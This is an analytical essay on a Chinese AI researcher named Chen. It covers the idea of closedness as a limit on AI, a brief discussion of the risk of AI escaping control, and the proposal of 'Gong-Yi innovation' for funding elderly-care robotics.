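Chen had changed direction before. In the 1990s, Chen worked on the theory of computation and then on theoretical AI, and spent several months a year in Beijing libraries to keep up with foreign research. This work led to "A logic of intention", which Global Times called the only paper by a Chinese scientist at the 1999 IJCAI conference. But Chen came to feel that such research merely followed the work of researchers in developed countries, and turned to building robots.

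Chen's main stated reason for taking up ethics was that AI was getting close to large-scale use. Chen told the South China Morning Post in January 2019 that there would be no need to discuss the ethics of AI if it were still far from being applied, but that research was worthwhile on technologies that might spread within 10 or 20 years. Chen also told Xinhua that many AI applications, unlike other technologies, could act autonomously, and that "no one knows for sure" what risks a humanoid robot would bring if it one day became part of daily life.

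Chen was more cautious in June 2019 than two years earlier. At the Shanghai conference in 2017, Chen had dismissed the fear that robots would become too clever, and said they would not harm people or have a big impact on society if development was gradual and controlled. By June 2019, Chen was asking how to weigh the efficiency of automation against the harm to people who lost their jobs. Chen's views had changed mostly on social effects. Chen still thought most of the risk came from how people applied AI, and contrasted AI with gene editing in this respect. The comparison was topical because the scientist He Jiankui had recently announced the first gene-edited babies. Chen hoped that discussion of AI would attract similar attention, but did not give the scandal as a reason for entering the field.

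In these interviews, Chen never named Jiajia as a reason for moving into AI ethics, and the "neither human nor thing" observation appeared in print about two years after the association had appointed Chen. Chen's example of a humanoid robot in daily life and the committee's interest in care of the elderly would both fit well with Jiajia having prompted the move. But the experience with Jiajia may have shaped the questions Chen asked about robot emotion without having led Chen into ethics.

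## Chen's account of AI's limits, risks and purpose

Chen's theory starts with what existing AI can do, then covers what might go wrong, what AI is for, and what kind of economy would use it for that purpose. The theory has roots in robotics research, where a familiar problem is that a home contains too many unknowns for a robot to model.

### Closedness

Chen (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, turned that problem into a general condition, closedness (封闭性). Existing AI methods suit a scenario only if people can limit it so that a finite model or dataset covers everything in it that matters.

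Both main kinds of AI need such a boundary. A program that reasons from a model can draw conclusions only about what the model contains. A robot whose model of a kitchen has no cat in it cannot work out that it should stop for one. A program that learns from examples may cope with a cat it has never seen, but nobody can be sure it will if the training data included nothing similar.

A closed scenario can still have an enormous number of possible states. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows up to 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷². But the rules are short, and nothing outside the board affects the game. A kitchen contains far fewer objects, yet nobody can list everything that might enter it.

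In 2017 the company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Chen used the program to argue that such abilities do not come wholly from autonomous learning, even though it seemed to have taught itself.

Chen's figures illustrate how much the program depended on its closed world. At each turn it had 362 options, the 361 points on the board and a pass. It ran 1,600 simulations before choosing, and it played 29 million training games against itself. It could do this because its designers had supplied the exact rules, including how to decide who had won. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the training involved roughly nine trillion simulations. A robot that practised opening a drawer once every ten seconds would need nearly three million years to make as many attempts.

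Chen is right that people did much of the work, but AlphaGo Zero found all its strategy for itself, including openings that human players had taken centuries to develop. DeepMind's later program MuZero needed even less help. It learned to predict the results of its moves instead of using the rules to look ahead, and played Go at least as well. But MuZero also practised in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. The two programs support Chen's claim that the methods needed a closed setting more strongly than they support the claim about autonomous learning.

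### Language models

Large language models are a harder test, because they learn from text on almost every subject and their users can ask about anything. *Logical Enhancement of Large Language Models and Industrial Innovation* (Chen, 2024) describes these models as predicting degrees of association, and uses a theory of this process to explain their strange behaviour. On such an account, a model can give a fluent wrong answer because words can go together naturally in a false sentence.

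Chen was then chief AI scientist at the Guangdong Academy of Sciences and still led the CAAI's committee on AI ethics and governance. The paper came out of a project on cooperation between people and robots in aircraft manufacturing. According to Chen, manufacturers need AI with specialist competence, logical reliability and broad knowledge, and the main difficulty is combining language models with older methods that Chen calls "forceful methods" (强力法). To solve this, Chen proposes "closing off" (封闭化) the system for a particular industry, which would also make it explainable and controllable.

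Suppose a technician tells such a system that a press is making a grinding noise. A language model could match the complaint to a fault in a checked list, which would supply the repair. A separate rule could prohibit any repair while the press has power. The language model might still pick the wrong fault, but it could not invent a repair or override the safety rule. In this case, engineers build closedness around a model whose training had no such boundary.

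Models now do many tasks without a boundary of this kind, such as writing software for almost any purpose a user can describe.

A computer is a fairly closed environment, and a model can run its code repeatedly, much as AlphaGo Zero could keep playing games. But no finite set of examples covers all the programs people might ask for. If closedness is meant as a limit on what AI can achieve, models' success at programming is evidence against it. Closedness is more plausible as a condition for relying on AI, since a model that usually writes good programs may still fail too often to control a factory.

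Mathematics is not closed in Chen's sense either, because no finite list covers all possible proofs. But a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a model can try many unfamiliar ideas and keep the ones that work. In a home, there may be no reliable way to tell whether a robot has comforted someone or merely kept them quiet.

People's ability to check the result therefore seems a better guide to what AI can do than their ability to describe the whole scenario in advance.

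### Three dangers

In December 2019, Chen distinguished three worries about AI in an article that 侯 summarised: that the technology would escape human control, that people would misuse it while it was immature, and that its wide use would do serious social harm.

On loss of control, Chen said that the people predicting AI would rule humanity were not experts in AI research, and that there was no firm evidence that it must happen. Chen considered it unrealistic in the short term, but said that people had to face the risk in the long term and needed objective scientific research on it more than subjective guesses.

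The remark about experts was wrong even then. Alan Turing, one of the founders of the field, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Two months before Chen's article appeared, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published *Human Compatible*, about how to keep control of machines more capable than people.

Chinese researchers soon raised the issue too. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warned that humanity might face major safety risks once AI became generally capable. They traced the danger to unexplainable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable autonomous consciousness. Their co-authors included Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, both prominent in Chinese AI. In 2023, hundreds of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,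 signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By June 2026, Fudan University had a report on the ethics of artificial superintelligence, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026).

None of this proves that AI will rule anyone. Chen's short-term forecast has held so far, and the call for objective research is still sound. But Chen doubted the danger partly because experts were supposedly silent about it, and that reason no longer applies.

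Chen treated misuse of AI as a present problem, arguing that companies were already harming privacy, safety and fairness because scientists, businesses and regulators did not understand AI ethics well enough and had no suitable rules. Chen nevertheless opposed slowing the industry down, saying that new industries always begin with problems that only further development of the technology and the industry can remove.

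The history of car safety gives this argument limited support. As the American car industry grew, its cars improved in many ways, but not all new ones had seat belts until federal rules required them in 1968, more than half a century after manufacturers began selling cars.

Chen's later diagnosis also fits poorly with the advice not to slow down. In the 2021 paper, Chen attributed problems such as privacy violations to codes of practice that lag behind the technology, poor prediction of long-term effects, and "ethical non-closedness" in traditional design. The last term probably means that designers define the limits of the technical task but leave ethical questions outside them. The designer of a camera that detects falls, for example, may specify every posture it must recognise but not who can watch the recordings. If rules lag behind products, releasing products faster will widen the gap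 unless rule-makers speed up as well.

The third worry was that AI might take many people's jobs faster than they could find new ones. Chen replied that much simple, mechanical work goes against human nature, and that companies were already short of people willing to do it. He said both this shortage and unemployment came from the relocation of industry and rising productivity, so the use of AI had become unavoidable.

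A shortage of workers makes automation less harmful where the shortage exists. But a factory that cannot fill its night shift in one province does not help a 50-year-old bookkeeper who has just lost a job in another. Even if automation is unavoidable, someone still has to decide who bears the losses. Chen had asked Xinhua much the same question six months earlier, and returned to the subject of employment when criticising how the market directs innovation.

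### Two tasks and a cycle

In the December 2019 article, Chen described the basic mission of AI ethics as giving AI ethical support so that AI and human well-being could exist in harmony and advance together. This mission has two tasks, encouraging AI to do good and preventing it from doing harm. The 2025 article on three principles for AI stays close to this idea. Its subtitle, as the USTC Robotics Lab gives it, describes a search for "harmonious coexistence" between machine intelligence and human well-being.

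The two tasks are very different because a company can avoid doing harm by doing nothing. If it never builds a care robot, it breaks no rule about privacy or safety. But even good prohibitions won't make it build one, so old people who need help still go without.

Chen's answer in 2019 was a cycle, which 侯 describes as follows:

1. Researchers work within ethical principles and detailed rules.
2. Companies turn the results into commercial products.
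3. The use of these products creates new social demand, which leads to more research.

For instance, researchers might develop a soft arm that can safely support a person's weight, and a company might sell it to help people out of bed. Families who bought it might then want help with washing, which would give the researchers a new problem to solve.

At a forum in Hangzhou, described in the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*, Chen argued that regulators should treat research and applications differently because research and its direct results are usually value-neutral, while applications are not. He classed a deep-learning algorithm as research because an ordinary user can do nothing with it, and a neural network trained with that algorithm on data from a particular field as an application.

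Some researchers dispute the view that the algorithm is neutral. In *人工智能+中国式养老的理论转向、算法风险与赋能路径*, a paper on AI in elderly care, Zhu Hui and Wu Zirui find risks in algorithms themselves as well as in their use and governance. The reading list for the USTC ethics course includes a 2020 paper by Piao Yi, Ye Bin and Xu Fei that analyses algorithms to discuss why AI is not value-neutral. An algorithm that minimises the average error, for example, will make large errors for a small group if this lowers the average by reducing errors for everyone else. A researcher chooses what to minimise before anyone trains or uses the algorithm, even if, as Chen could reply, the harm begins only with training and use.

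The cycle's second step has a more practical weakness. If research reaches people only through commercial products, needs that nobody can profitably meet are left out. Chen turned to this problem in the September 2020 paper in *Philosophical Research* (哲学研究) on the goals, tasks and path of AI ethics. There Chen called for a move from "traditional innovation", which values only economic benefit, to "Gong-Yi innovation" (公义创新), which also values social benefit and accommodates different cultural traditions.

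### Gong-Yi innovation and who would pay for it

The economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation as bringing new combinations of resources to market for profit. At the Hangzhou forum, Chen acknowledged that this system is efficient, satisfies users and produces tax revenue. But Chen said it has no other ethical constraints and works badly where a social need offers too little profit, as with care of the elderly and long-term employment. Chen also blamed the system for digital divides, hardening class divisions and a "low desire society", in which people lose interest in consuming or getting ahead. Chen concluded that the system causes more ethical problems, and worse ones, than technology does.

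Chen thought that adding ethical constraints to the existing system could deal with simple problems such as unfair algorithms and insecure data, but could not remove a deeper conflict between commerce and ethics. For example, if a regulator required care robots to protect their users' privacy, selling them in a poor village would still not become profitable.

Gong-Yi innovation would therefore combine market and non-market resources justly. The name joins the characters for "public" (公) and "righteousness" (义), and the forum's English report translates it as innovation for the sake of public justice. Chen became a fellow of the Berggruen Institute's China Center for 2021–2022 and planned a project on advancing technology and Gong-Yi innovation together. The institute traces the concept to the Dao of Daoism, *ren* (humaneness) in Confucianism, and justice in Greek philosophy.

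These traditions can conflict. Confucian ethics gives children a special duty to their parents, so a follower might want a robot to help a daughter look after her father at home. Someone who starts from equal justice might worry more about old people without children, and would send the robot to them first. A theory that draws on both traditions still needs a way to decide who gets the robot when there is only one.

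Chen's main example is care of the elderly, a very large need. China had about 310 million people aged 60 or over in 2024, or 22 per cent of the population, according to official figures cited by Zhu and Wu. Most do not need daily care, but many of those who do will not appear in a company's sales forecasts. In *银发无界* (2026), Feng Runhuan and Xu Tongcan of Tsinghua University found that much of the need for care stays within families, who cannot buy services to meet it because supply and demand are mismatched. The company Xiaocheng Group funded and assisted the study, though Feng and Xu did the analysis independently.

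An example shows what a just combination might mean. Suppose home care with a robot costs 1,500 yuan a month per person, and a pensioner can pay 900. An ordinary company will not offer the service. But if the local health fund expects to save 400 yuan a month on hospital stays and contributes that amount, and volunteers take over visits that would have cost 250, the total comes to 1,550 yuan and the service can run. If the fund saves only 200 yuan, the total falls to 1,350 and the service fails. The service therefore depends on whether the social benefit is real and whether the organisation that gains from it agrees to pay.

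Chen's general answer to who pays is that market and non-market contributors would share the cost. At the forum, Chen spoke of integrating and upgrading the effective elements of both the market and human nature, which suggests that the arrangement would rely partly on goodwill. But Chen did not say there how families, companies, volunteers and the state would split the cost.

A simpler remedy would be for public insurance to give the pensioner another 600 yuan a month for care. An ordinary company could then sell the service at a price that covered its costs, without a new theory of innovation. Chen's best reply would be that money alone does not create suitable services. Feng and Xu's findings give this some support, since they treat the mismatch between supply and demand as a separate problem from low incomes and the urban-rural gap. But low incomes are still a large part of the problem,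 and giving people money addresses them more directly than a new way of organising innovation.

The 2021 paper's references include Siobhan O'Mahony's study of community-managed software projects, which are a possible model for the non-market part. Volunteers and companies often build such software together, and anyone can then copy it at almost no cost. The same arrangement could work for a care robot's software, but it would be much harder to extend to the care itself, because a volunteer who spends an hour helping one old person wash has to spend another hour helping the next.
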